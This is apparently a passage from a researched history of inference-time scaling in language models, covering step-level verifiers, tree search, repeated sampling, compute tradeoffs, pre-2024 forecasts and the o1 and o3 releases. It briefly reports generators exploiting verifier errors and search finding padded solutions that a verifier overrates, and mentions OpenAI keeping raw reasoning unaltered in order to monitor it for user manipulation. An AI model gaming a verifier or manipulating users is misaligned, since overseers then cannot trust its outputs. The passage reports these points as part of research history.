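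Wang and colleagues tried weighting each solution by the probability the model assigned to it. This did no better than counting votes, because the probabilities were about the same for right and wrong solutions.

### Checking each step

Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifiers with outcome supervision, which labels a solution only by whether its final answer is correct. A solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning therefore counted as a good example, and the label on a wrong solution didn't show where the error was. Process supervision, the alternative, labels every step.

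In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) tried process supervision on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Human labellers read solutions from a model based on GPT-4 and marked each step as correct, incorrect or unclear, normally stopping at the first mistake. This produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Lightman and colleagues then trained a verifier to predict these labels, and scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. Ten steps at 99% each give a score of about 90%, but lowering one step to 10% reduces the score to about 9%.

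The generator wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the solution that the step-level verifier scored highest was right 78.2% of the time. The step-level verifier beat both an outcome verifier and a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On questions from exams published after the model's training data had been collected, with 100 solutions to choose from, it got 72.9% right, against 63.8% for the outcome verifier and 61.3% for the majority vote.

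This comparison was uneven because the two verifiers had trained on different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large step-level verifier replaced the human labellers and both kinds of verifier trained on the same solutions. The verifiers trained on step-level labels still performed better. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues had found little difference between the two methods on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues think that study used too few step labels to show the advantage.

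"Let's Verify Step by Step" used the verifier only to choose among solutions. It described training the generator with reinforcement learning as "a natural next step" but deliberately left it out.

Human labels are expensive, so later projects replaced them with labels estimated from samples. Math-Shepherd, for instance, has a model complete the solution several times from a given step, and rates the step by how often the completions reach the right answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) still trains a verifier on step labels, but takes them from Lean, a computer proof checker, and applies the verifier to proofs written in ordinary language.

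Step-level verifiers have had two main problems. In a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, cited in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), existing step-level verifiers mostly failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than general models prompted to criticise each step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that a step-level verifier is itself a trained model, so a generator can learn to exploit its mistakes, while comparing a final answer with the known solution leaves much less to exploit.

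### Searching over partial solutions

Scores for unfinished solutions can also guide a search. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) built such a search around GPT-4 without further training. Their main test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24.

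The search takes three rounds, one for each equation. In each round, GPT-4 proposes several possible next equations. It then judges whether the numbers left over can still make 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and does this three times for each proposal. The program keeps the five most promising partial solutions and drops the rest. On 100 fairly hard games, Yao and colleagues got these results:

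| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4% |
| Vote among 100 chains | 9% |
| 100 chains, counting a game as solved if any chain is right | 49% |
| Tree search, keeping one partial solution | 45% |
| Tree search, keeping five | 74% |

The full search produced about 5,500 tokens per game, fewer than the 6,700 in 100 chains of thought, though it cost more at OpenAI's prices ($0.74 against $0.47). About 60% of the single chains had failed after the first equation, because the remaining numbers could no longer make 24. Unlike a single chain, the search can drop a bad equation and continue with another.

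The 49% figure also shows the limits of the coverage formula. GPT-4 solved some games fairly often and about half of them almost never, so a forecast based on its average success rate of 4% is far too optimistic. If every game had that success rate, 100 attempts would solve 98% of them.

The Game of 24 suits search unusually well because it has exact rules, few moves and a clear goal. There are at most 3,888 ways to choose the three equations, and an ordinary program can try them all in an instant. On GSM8K, a simple version of the method gained only four points over a single chain of thought, scoring 90% against 86%. The search also needed a strong model, and with the weaker GPT-3.5 it solved only 19% of the games. It solved 64% when GPT-4 proposed equations and GPT-3.5 judged them, but only 31% when the roles were reversed, so the stronger model helped more with proposing equations than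 with judging them.

Poor judgement hurt the results more in small crosswords, where GPT-4 sometimes rejected a correct entry because the word was rare. The search solved four of the 20 puzzles, and would have solved seven if it had always picked the best grid it had found.

### Ten thousand attempts

By 2024 cheap open models made it practical to measure coverage over many more attempts per problem. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 independent solutions per problem in mathematics and programming. Coverage rose smoothly for almost every model. On a set of competitive programming problems, the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. The exceptions were the Pythia models, which were trained on less code and solved none of those problems in 10,000 attempts at each.

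For most models and tasks, a formula with two fitted numbers, a and b, described the curve well:

coverage ≈ exp(a × k^b).

Both a and b are negative. With a = −2 and b = −0.3, for example, coverage is 14% after one attempt, 37% after ten, 61% after 100, 78% after 1,000 and 88% after 10,000. The first two tenfold increases in attempts add 23 or 24 points each, which looks like a log-linear gain, but then the curve flattens.

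The spread of difficulty within a test can explain this shape. A problem that the model solves once in 100 attempts usually takes about 100 attempts to solve, and one that it solves once in 1,000 takes about 1,000. If a test has about as many problems at each of these levels, every tenfold increase in attempts adds a similar number of solved problems. Brown and colleagues also found that models from the same family had curves of nearly the same shape, shifted sideways. A better model reached a given coverage with fewer attempts than a weaker one, but both had to multiply their attempts by about the same factor to reach a higher level. The fit was less exact than for training scaling laws, and it was poor for one of the models on formal proofs.

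Their best-known result comes from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source software. The model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fixed 43% in a single attempt. With only five attempts, the DeepSeek model was also cheaper than its rivals when all three used the same software tools:

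| Model | Attempts per bug | Bugs fixed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

The 56% is the share of bugs for which at least one of the 250 attempts passed the benchmark's grading tests. A programmer with a new bug seldom has a test that recognises the correct fix, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than to what a user would get. For 11.3% of the bugs, the tests could pass the same code on one run and fail it on another, though leaving those bugs out made little difference to the results.

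Without an automatic checker, most of the benefit of repeated sampling disappeared. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, attempt 128 problems from MATH and tried three ways of choosing an answer: a majority vote, the highest score from a general-purpose scoring model, and a vote weighted by those scores.

| Attempts per problem | Coverage | Best of the three selection methods |
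|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.9% | 40.5% |
| 10,000 | 98.4% | 41.4% |

With a hundred times as much computation, the system generated a right answer among its attempts for nearly all the remaining problems, but the share of problems for which its final answer was correct rose by less than one percentage point.

Some of that coverage may be luck, since many MATH answers are small whole numbers. A Pythia model with only 160 million parameters reached 57% coverage on MATH after 10,000 attempts, and it probably could not reason its way through most of those problems. Guessing does not seem to be the main explanation for Llama's coverage, though. Brown and colleagues read 105 of its GSM8K solutions that reached the right answer and found the reasoning sound in more than 90% of them. A good enough verifier could therefore have used the reasoning to help identify correct solutions.

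### Matching the method to the question

In August 2024, a month before o1, Snell, Lee and colleagues published *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, a study of how best to use a fixed amount of inference compute. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on the same 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues had used. To measure difficulty, they had the model attempt each problem 2,048 times and sorted the problems into five equal groups by success rate.

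They tested two approaches. One used a step-level verifier, either to choose among finished solutions or to guide a search. They first trained the verifier on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues, but those labels were for GPT-4's solutions, which were written differently from PaLM 2's. Even when the verifier was used only to choose among finished PaLM 2 solutions, it picked ones it had mistakenly scored highly. They switched to labels derived from sampled completions, as in Math-Shepherd.

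Searching step by step beat choosing among finished solutions when there were few samples, but the advantage disappeared and sometimes reversed as the number of samples grew. On easy questions, more search made the answers worse because it found solutions that the verifier scored too highly, such as ones padded with repetitive steps or only a step or two long. The most elaborate search, which looked several steps ahead before scoring, generally did worst for the amount of compute it used.

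The other approach was to revise answers in sequence. Snell and colleagues trained the model to do this on examples in which up to four wrong attempts came before a right one. Accuracy kept rising gradually over much longer chains of revisions than the model had seen in training. But the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones when it revised them again, so a vote or a verifier had to choose the best answer from the whole chain. Revising in sequence was slightly more accurate than making the same number of independent attempts.

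The best method depended on the question's difficulty. Revisions alone worked best on easy questions, where the first attempt was usually on the right track. A mixture of revisions and fresh starts worked better on harder ones. Choosing the best method for each level of difficulty matched or nearly matched ordinary sampling with as little as a quarter of the computation, such as 64 samples instead of 256. That comparison excludes the 2,048 attempts used to measure each question's difficulty. Unless difficulty could be estimated with less computation, those attempts would use far more than the method saved.

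Snell and colleagues then compared the small model with one about 14 times larger that answered each question once. For a fair comparison, both options should use the same total computation, including training. A token takes three times as much computation in training as in use, so if the larger model has M times the parameters, the smaller one can use

M + 3 × (M − 1) × (training tokens ÷ tokens generated in use)

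times its normal inference compute. The answer depends heavily on how much people use the model. For M = 14, the three cases they tested work out as follows:

| Tokens generated in use, relative to training tokens | Inference compute available to the small model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 times as many | about 258 times normal |
| 0.79 times as many | about 63 times normal |
| 22 times as many | about 16 times normal |

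With light use, the small model generally did better on easy and intermediate questions. With heavy use, it still did better on easy questions, but the larger model did better on harder ones. On the hardest fifth of questions, no method made much progress at any budget. A larger model was the better choice there, because a verifier has few right answers to select when the model almost never produces one.

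The comparison somewhat favored the small model. The larger one got no extra inference compute. It had also trained on the same amount of text, although Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that developers should increase text and parameters together. Later work supports the main finding that no single method is best. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the right strategy also depends on the model and the verifier. With a well-chosen strategy, a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter one on the same 500 problems. In the 2026 thesis *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time*, Snell added two drawbacks of inference compute: users wait longer, and the model repeats the same work for related questions.

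### Training on successful reasoning

Researchers could also use a model's right answers to train it. Zelikman and colleagues published the best-known early version, STaR ("Self-Taught Reasoner"), in 2022. The model writes out its reasoning for each question in a training set, and the researchers keep the solutions that end in the right answer. For questions it got wrong, they tell it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. They train the original model on all the successful reasoning, then repeat the process with the improved model.

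The STaR experiments used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. STaR raised GPT-J's score on CommonsenseQA to 72.5%, compared with 60.0% after training on the answers alone. A version of GPT-3 some thirty times larger, trained on the answers, scored about the same. On GSM8K, GPT-J with STaR reached only 10.7%.

STaR is close to reinforcement learning with a reward of one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one. It also has the weakness of outcome supervision, since bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer goes into the training set. A later Google method, ReST-EM, applied a similar loop to larger models. Both methods were meant to make reasoning of ordinary length more accurate, not to train a model to reason for much longer.

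### What researchers expected in mid-2024

By August 2024, researchers had published several smooth curves of performance against inference compute. Jones had plotted them for Hex, Lightman and colleagues for up to 1,860 solutions per problem, and Brown and colleagues for up to 10,000. Brown and colleagues also cited Ryan Greenblatt's log-linear curve for repeated sampling on the ARC visual puzzles. Nearly all the curves for language models measured parallel scaling. The closest to a curve for longer reasoning was Snell and colleagues' curve for repeated revisions.

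Most published work on method pointed towards search and better verifiers. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) names four projects that had built ways of labelling steps automatically. In June 2024, *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* still treated the supply of step labels as a main obstacle. The focus on search and verifiers was reasonable given the evidence. Search had worked in Go. Sampling already produced right answers that nobody could pick out, so a better verifier looked like the obvious thing to build.

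The parts of a simpler method were also public. Computers could check the answers to mathematics problems, and STaR had trained a model on its own successes. But STaR's results on mathematics were modest, and Snell and colleagues expected future models to learn to check and revise their work during pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. A well-read outsider would probably have expected progress to come from combining a language model with a search program and a step-level verifier. DeepSeek later reported that neither search nor step-level verification had worked for it.

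## What was predicted before September 2024

Between 2019 and June 2024, at least six public texts or statements came close to predicting inference scaling. All of them got the direction right, but they differed in how specific they were about the method, the date and the cost. The people at OpenAI who built o1 did not know the method either until about mid-2023.

### The general idea, 2019 to 2021

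In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that AI researchers had spent seventy years repeating the mistake of building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helped for a while, but the programs then lost to simpler methods that used far more computation. Sutton reasoned that because computation keeps getting cheaper, methods that can use more of it eventually win. He named search and learning as two methods that seem to scale without limit.

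Sutton's essay anticipated o1 only loosely. It endorsed search, which is a use of inference compute, but its evidence for search came only from chess and Go. Its examples from speech recognition and computer vision, which are closer to language, were about learning. Sutton gave no date or rate of improvement and did not explain what search would mean in ordinary text. A researcher following the essay in 2023 could have justified tree search over partial solutions as easily as reinforcement learning on final answers. The essay was more useful as a warning about methods such as paying people to label every step of a solution. Such labels build human ideas about reasoning into the system, and Sutton's history suggests that methods of this kind help at first and then stall.

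Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, was much more specific in *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021). He told the next five years as a story, writing each year as the most plausible continuation of the one before. In the story, training runs grow to about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and then stop growing. By 2025 developers have lost interest in bigger models and care about "making them run longer, in bureaucracies of various designs, before giving their answers". A bureaucracy here is a program that links many calls to a model, each with its own job. Developers train the whole bureaucracy with reinforcement learning, starting with the negotiation game Diplomacy.

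Kokotajlo, who was outside the big laboratories, made this prediction three years before o1, and his date was right to within a year. His reasoning was less accurate. He expected developers to turn to longer thinking because training runs had stopped growing, but that was not why they did so. Training runs kept growing, and Grok 4 used about ten times the computation at which he expected them to stall.

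In the story's entry for 2024, Kokotajlo also describes systems that reason in a "stream of consciousness", writing notes to themselves and reading them back. He expected this to disappoint even after extra training, because the model would get distracted and end in gibberish. That fairly described the models of 2021, but o1, released in September 2024, reasons in very nearly this way. The story's bureaucracies resemble the AI agents that came later more than they resemble o1.

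Kokotajlo discussed the essay in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. For each technology, he had asked what the obvious next step would be. For example, a model that predicts text can be made to generate text, then to generate a lot of it to reach a better answer, and then to work with copies of itself. He thought he had "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years".

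### Exchange rates, 2023

Neither Sutton nor Kokotajlo put a number on what longer thinking would be worth. In July 2023 Villalobos and Atkinson did so in Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*. They collected published data on several techniques and asked how much inference compute a developer would have to add in order to train with less and still get the same performance. Their answer depended on the task:

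| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't depend on particular facts or skills | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks that need reasoning in sequence or divide into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks where a computer can check many attempts cheaply, such as programming | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

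GPT-4 was trained with roughly 100 times as much compute as GPT-3. The researchers concluded that, for some tasks, a developer could already use GPT-4 to imitate a model larger than any in existence.

Developers can trade training compute for inference compute, or the reverse, only over a limited range. On a chart with inference compute on the horizontal axis and training compute on the vertical one, the combinations that give equal performance form a curve shaped roughly like an L. The trade is possible near the corner. On the vertical part of the curve, inference compute is already at its minimum, and more training can't reduce it further. On the horizontal part, more inference no longer makes up for less training.

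In Villalobos and Atkinson's extension of Jones's experiments on the board game Hex, the rate at which search could replace training depended on how strong the player was. For weak players, about 40 times as much search replaced ten times as much training, while for strong players, 13 times as much search replaced 40 times as much training. At perfect play, no further trade between the two was possible.

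Their programming data came from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes many candidate programs for each problem. When AlphaCode could submit only ten candidates, using 28 times as much inference compute could replace ten times as much training. Generating more candidates beyond that did not help, because the filter that chose which ones to submit could not find the good ones. With unlimited submissions, the tradeoff extended much further, up to a million times the inference compute. They had little confidence in that figure, which came from extending a fitted curve over twice the range of the data. On a mathematics test, the gains from extra samples levelled off even when a single correct attempt was enough to solve a problem.

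Theirs was the most careful public study of the subject, but it had to leave out chain of thought, the technique that mattered most a year later. The row for it in their summary was nearly empty. They had found little data on how it scaled, and a user could either ask for written steps or not, with no way to vary the amount. The closest result to a scaling curve was for Tree of Thoughts, whose accuracy rose roughly log-linearly with the number of partial solutions it examined.

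Their general rate has held up reasonably well. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared reasoning models by training compute. To score 70% on GPQA, the best models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, and those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. That is a factor of 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, though Ruiloba Portilla gives it as 1.4. Both figures are within the predicted range of one to two. The comparison is rough because the models differ in more than their training compute. A token from a smaller model also usually takes less computation, so the difference in inference compute may be less than 14-fold.

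Villalobos and Atkinson wrongly expected the more capable, slower versions of models to stay inside the laboratories or go to a few customers. They estimated that answering one query a day from each of 300 million people, at 1,000 tokens per answer, would take about ten times the computation over a year of training a model the size of GPT-3. A company with that many users would therefore have a strong reason to keep answers short. But OpenAI sold o1 to ordinary subscribers from its first day, and falling prices later weakened the argument further. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad index fell by a median of 73-fold a year, with very wide variation.

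### What prompting and checking were worth

Five months later, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) looked more widely at anything a developer could do to improve a model after its main training. It measured each technique by its compute-equivalent gain, C′ / C. Here C is the compute used to train a model, and C′ is the estimated training compute that a model without the technique would need to do as well as the first model does with it.

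Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. These are the ones closest to inference scaling:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | more than 9 | 10 times |
| An agent that searches over attempts at a programming task | more than 10 | about 80 times |
| A verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | more than 26 | 200 times |
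| Training the verifier on step labels instead of final answers | about 8 | no change |
| Tree of Thoughts | too little data | 100 times |

In this table, chain of thought gave a gain of nine for ten times the computation, while the verifier gave a gain of 26 for 200 times. A reader in December 2023 could have concluded that written reasoning offered the most gain relative to the computation it used, and wondered what would happen if a model could do much more of it.

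But the estimates were too weak to support that conclusion. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on other people's results. Their chain-of-thought estimate compared two sizes of Google's PaLM, and the larger one had trained on too little text for its size, which understated the benefit of scaling up and so overstated the gain from the technique. With another family of models they got much lower figures. Their estimate for step labels assumed that scores rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute. A model with 200 times the compute scored 20 points higher, and step labels added 8 points, so the labels were equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8. The same kind of calculation gave a gain of 1.2 million times for one combination of techniques on competition mathematics, which they thought implausible.

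They predicted that cheap techniques would continue to improve models, because researchers kept improving on earlier techniques and larger models often benefited more. They were less hopeful about voting and choosing the best of many attempts, which might be "one time gains". They suspected that techniques for the same task would add progressively less when combined, and didn't know whether the gains had a ceiling.

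This forecast was good on the size of the gain. Ruiloba Portilla cites a compute-equivalent gain of about ten for reasoning models on several science and mathematics tests, well inside the range that Davidson and colleagues had found for older techniques. But Davidson and colleagues had no basis for predicting when the gain would come. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, a follow-up for the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to turn their figures into a trend over time, but mainly concluded that there was not enough data.

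### A general way to think for longer

In February 2023, while still at Meta's AI research laboratory FAIR, Noam Brown, the co-creator of the poker program Libratus, discussed language models in a podcast interview, Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023). He pointed out that developers were focusing on larger training runs while the computation per answer stayed fixed. He said that finding a way to use more computation per answer would bring "huge, huge gains". The methods that had worked in poker and Go were specific to those games, and he said that how to build a general method was an open question.

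When he joined OpenAI that July, Brown wrote on Twitter that he would look for such a method. He estimated that search had improved AlphaGo Zero as much as about 100,000 times more training would have. He wrote that a general version for language models might make answers 1,000 times slower and more expensive, but that people would pay that for something like a new cancer drug.

Brown had the right problem, the right analogy and a rough idea of the cost. His statement is harder to credit as a forecast, because nearly all of it was conditional. He said the gains would be large if somebody found a general method, which would still have been true if nobody had found one.

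Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, published three months before o1, removed most of the conditions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that models could use only a few hundred tokens coherently on a problem, and that this wasted much of what they could already do. He set out what more tokens would mean by comparing them with his own working time:

| Tokens spent on a problem | Equivalent human working time |
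|---|---|
| Hundreds (ChatGPT at the time) | A few minutes |
| Thousands | Half an hour |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek |
| Millions | Multiple months |

The rows fit a person thinking at about 100 tokens a minute, or 24,000 tokens in four hours and 240,000 in a 40-hour week. They convert only the length of the thinking, so a model that produces a week's worth of tokens has not necessarily done a week's work.

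Aschenbrenner thought models might be missing only a few skills, and that a fairly small amount of reinforcement learning might teach them to notice their errors, make plans and try different solutions. This method is close to the one OpenAI announced in September 2024. If the trade-off found in Hex also held for language models, 10,000 times as much inference compute would have the same effect as about 1,000 times as much training compute. That was very uncertain, for the same reasons that games were a doubtful guide to language.

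Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected on 2 August that Aschenbrenner's case for artificial general intelligence by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The release of o1 six weeks later supported what Aschenbrenner had written about inference compute, but it could not show when general intelligence would arrive.

### Forecasts that counted training compute

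Most quantitative forecasts of the period were based mainly on training compute. The best-known long-range example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated how much training compute a transformative AI system would need and when somebody could afford it. Kokotajlo used Cotra's cost trends in his story, where a training run that would have cost a billion dollars in 2020 costs ten million in 2025. A forecaster could therefore accept that framework and still expect models to run longer.

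Villalobos and Atkinson wrote that the effect of inference compute on capabilities had received less attention than the effect of training. Davidson and colleagues found "little focus in the AI forecasting literature" on improvements made after training.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later scorecard, gives his assumption that training compute grows by half an order of magnitude, or about threefold, each year. At that rate, a technique with a compute-equivalent gain of ten is worth two years of growth in training compute. A forecaster who correctly predicted the growth of training runs but left out reasoning models would have predicted progress about two years too late on tasks where reasoning helps, and roughly on time elsewhere.

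In talks in 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued instead that longer output should make a model's answers worse, as it did for the long chains of thought of 2022. He assumed that every token a model writes has a small chance of introducing a mistake that permanently takes the answer off course. The argument fails if a model can notice a mistake and go back, because an early error then no longer ruins the rest.

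### What OpenAI knew, and when

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that in mid-2023 a research project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced him OpenAI could scale the training of reasoning models, which formed their own chains of thought. He and a colleague, Szymon, spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetime.

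Pachocki wrote this three years later, and OpenAI has an interest in appearing farsighted, but the date is plausible. It falls in the same summer when Villalobos and Atkinson could find almost no data on how chain of thought scaled, and a little over a year before OpenAI released o1.

OpenAI's researchers were less certain than this suggests. Soon after o1's release, three of them gave an interview on the investment firm Sequoia Capital's podcast, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Brown said there had been conviction that something in this direction would work, "but the actual path to get here was never clear". Much of the research failed, and the company's leaders kept funding it. Akkaya had originally expected robotics to lead to general intelligence, and said that for a long time it was not obvious to her that reasoning would.

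Lightman's account is the most informative. He was the lead author of "Let's Verify Step by Step" and had spent most of his time at OpenAI trying to improve models at mathematics, including several systems built for the purpose. Then a model trained with the new method scored higher than all of them. Its chains of thought were also different, because when the model got stuck, it wrote that something was wrong and stepped back to look for another approach. Until he read that output, Lightman had shared a version of LeCun's doubt, thinking he would never see this from a model that only predicts one token after another. Brown remembered that letting the model think for longer was at first one of the baselines to try, and that the ability to backtrack largely emerged from it.

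In November 2023 Reuters reported that some people at OpenAI saw a project called Q* as a possible breakthrough, and that it could solve mathematics problems at grade-school level. This was of little use to outsiders, because OpenAI had already reported in March that GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, with chain-of-thought prompting. The name also misled many people about the method, because it reminded them of A*, a classic search algorithm. A much better clue came in July 2024, two months before o1 was released. Reuters reported on a reasoning project called Strawberry, which was OpenAI's name for o1 during development, and one of its sources compared the method to STaR, in which a model trains on its own successful reasoning.

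An outsider could have known the direction from 2021 and a rough exchange rate between training and inference compute from July 2023. Good hints about the method came only in June and July 2024, both from people with some connection to OpenAI. Aschenbrenner said his essay drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field, "or SF-gossip", so nobody can tell how much of his best prediction an outsider could have worked out. Before mid-2023 insiders also believed in the idea but had no method that worked, and their advantage was mainly that they were allowed to keep trying.

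The timing may also have depended on how good the underlying models were, a condition that was hard to see from outside. According to the notes for a later interview with Brown, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, this kind of reasoning could only have come after GPT-4. That fits the earlier finding that small models got worse when they wrote out their steps. If the claim is right, a forecaster in 2021 had to predict how good the underlying models would become before predicting when longer thinking would help.

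### The predictions scored

The table scores each prediction on the five features set out at the beginning. "None" means the forecaster made no claim specific enough to be proved wrong.

| | Direction | Shape | Working method | Timing | Size and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton, 2019 | Right, in general terms | None | Learning right, search doubtful | None | None |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Right | None | Reinforcement learning right; games and linked model calls wrong for o1 | Right within a year | None |
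| Brown, February and July 2023 | Right | None | Left open | None | Very large gain, up to 1,000 times the cost |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, July 2023 | Right | Right that gains level off | Chain of thought listed but not measured | None | Exchange rate about right, public access wrong |
| Davidson and colleagues, December 2023 | Right | None | Existing techniques only | None | Typical gain about right |
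| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Right | Borrowed from Hex | Largely right | Right, three months ahead | Large gain, counted in tokens and not in money |

Everyone in the table did equally well on direction. The column for shape is the emptiest because, before o1, no outsider had a model that kept improving when a single line of reasoning was made ten or a hundred times longer. Only Kokotajlo gave a date more than a few months in advance. Aschenbrenner has the best row, but because of where he had worked, he is the least likely to have based his predictions on public evidence alone.

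### Failed predictions from the same years

A table like this makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because people remember these texts for what came true. Kokotajlo's essay contains dozens of predictions, and several were wrong. He expected AI propaganda to divide the internet into separate territories by 2026, but conceded in the interview with Collier that he had basically missed on this. He predicted that the chip shortage would ease in 2024, when it was getting worse. He expected useful agents to come from training language models on games, but developers trained them on mathematics, programming and web research instead. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which is full of praise for the essay, adds that AI matched people at Diplomacy in 2022, not in 2025 as he had predicted.

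That is still a very good record for five years of detailed guesses, and Kokotajlo had warned that reality would quickly diverge from the story. But a reader in 2021 could not have known which parts to trust. Anyone who believed all of it would have expected chain-of-thought reasoning to disappoint in 2024 and models to run longer in 2025. An investor or government acting on the 2024 entry would have put money into elaborate software around the model and given up on chain-of-thought reasoning just before it began to work.

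The experts closest to the problem had better data but made similar mistakes. Much of the research published in 2023 and early 2024 focused on search and step-level verifiers. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues had extrapolated that only an impractically large model could solve 80% of GSM8K in one attempt, but GPT-4 passed that mark within two years. LeCun's argument and Lightman's early doubts were based on a real weakness of the models available at the time. In each case a forecaster mistook a limit of current models for a limit of the approach. Most of the people who turned out to be right about longer thinking had not explained beforehand how that limit would be overcome.

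## The first reasoning models, September 2024 to January 2025

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. ChatGPT users got an early version, o1-preview, the same day. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 on mathematics. DeepSeek also explained how it had made the model.

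### OpenAI's two charts

The announcement, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), has two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. Each AIME paper has 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a computer can mark the answers. One chart plots accuracy against the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute o1 used to answer. Both charts show compute on a logarithmic scale, and accuracy rises in a roughly straight line on each. The second chart showed that o1 kept improving as it thought for longer, which no outsider had been able to measure.

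OpenAI ran o1 at its highest thinking setting for most of its tests:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, vote among 64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces, a programming contest (rating) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

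The gains were largest on problems that take many steps. On GPQA Diamond, o1 scored 33 points higher than GPT-4o in physics but only eight higher in biology. Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some language tasks.

Parallel scaling still helped, and o1 scored 93% on AIME when a learned scoring model chose among 1,000 attempts. OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The model wrote many more programs than the 50 that contestants may submit per problem, so OpenAI used a selection procedure to choose which to submit. The model scored 213 points this way, while 50 programs picked at random would have averaged 156. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, above the gold medal threshold. As in earlier work on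 repeated sampling, the model could write correct programs that the selection procedure failed to pick.

OpenAI withheld many details. The horizontal axes of its charts had no numbers, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the line covered a tenfold or a ten-thousandfold range of compute, or how much compute each extra point of accuracy took. OpenAI said little about its method except that it used large-scale reinforcement learning. It published a few complete chains of thought from o1-preview, but users saw only model-written summaries. OpenAI said it wanted to monitor the raw reasoning for signs that, for example, the model was manipulating the user. It therefore had to leave the reasoning unaltered, without training it to follow company policies, and it didn't want to show users text that lacked this training. It also cited competitive advantage. Rivals could train their own models on visible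 reasoning, and within months several groups were doing so with reasoning from other companies' models.

OpenAI's secrecy left outsiders guessing how o1 worked. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the Alignment Forum, concluded that o1 used no explicit search algorithm and that reinforcement learning had made it better at searching within its own chain of thought. This fits what OpenAI's researchers said in interviews, but many groups trying to reproduce o1 instead built tree searches or systems that combined several models.

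### o3 and the price of an answer

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced results for o3, o1's successor. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems commissioned by Epoch AI, o3 scored about 25%, while no earlier model had scored above 2%. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of its problems. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it.

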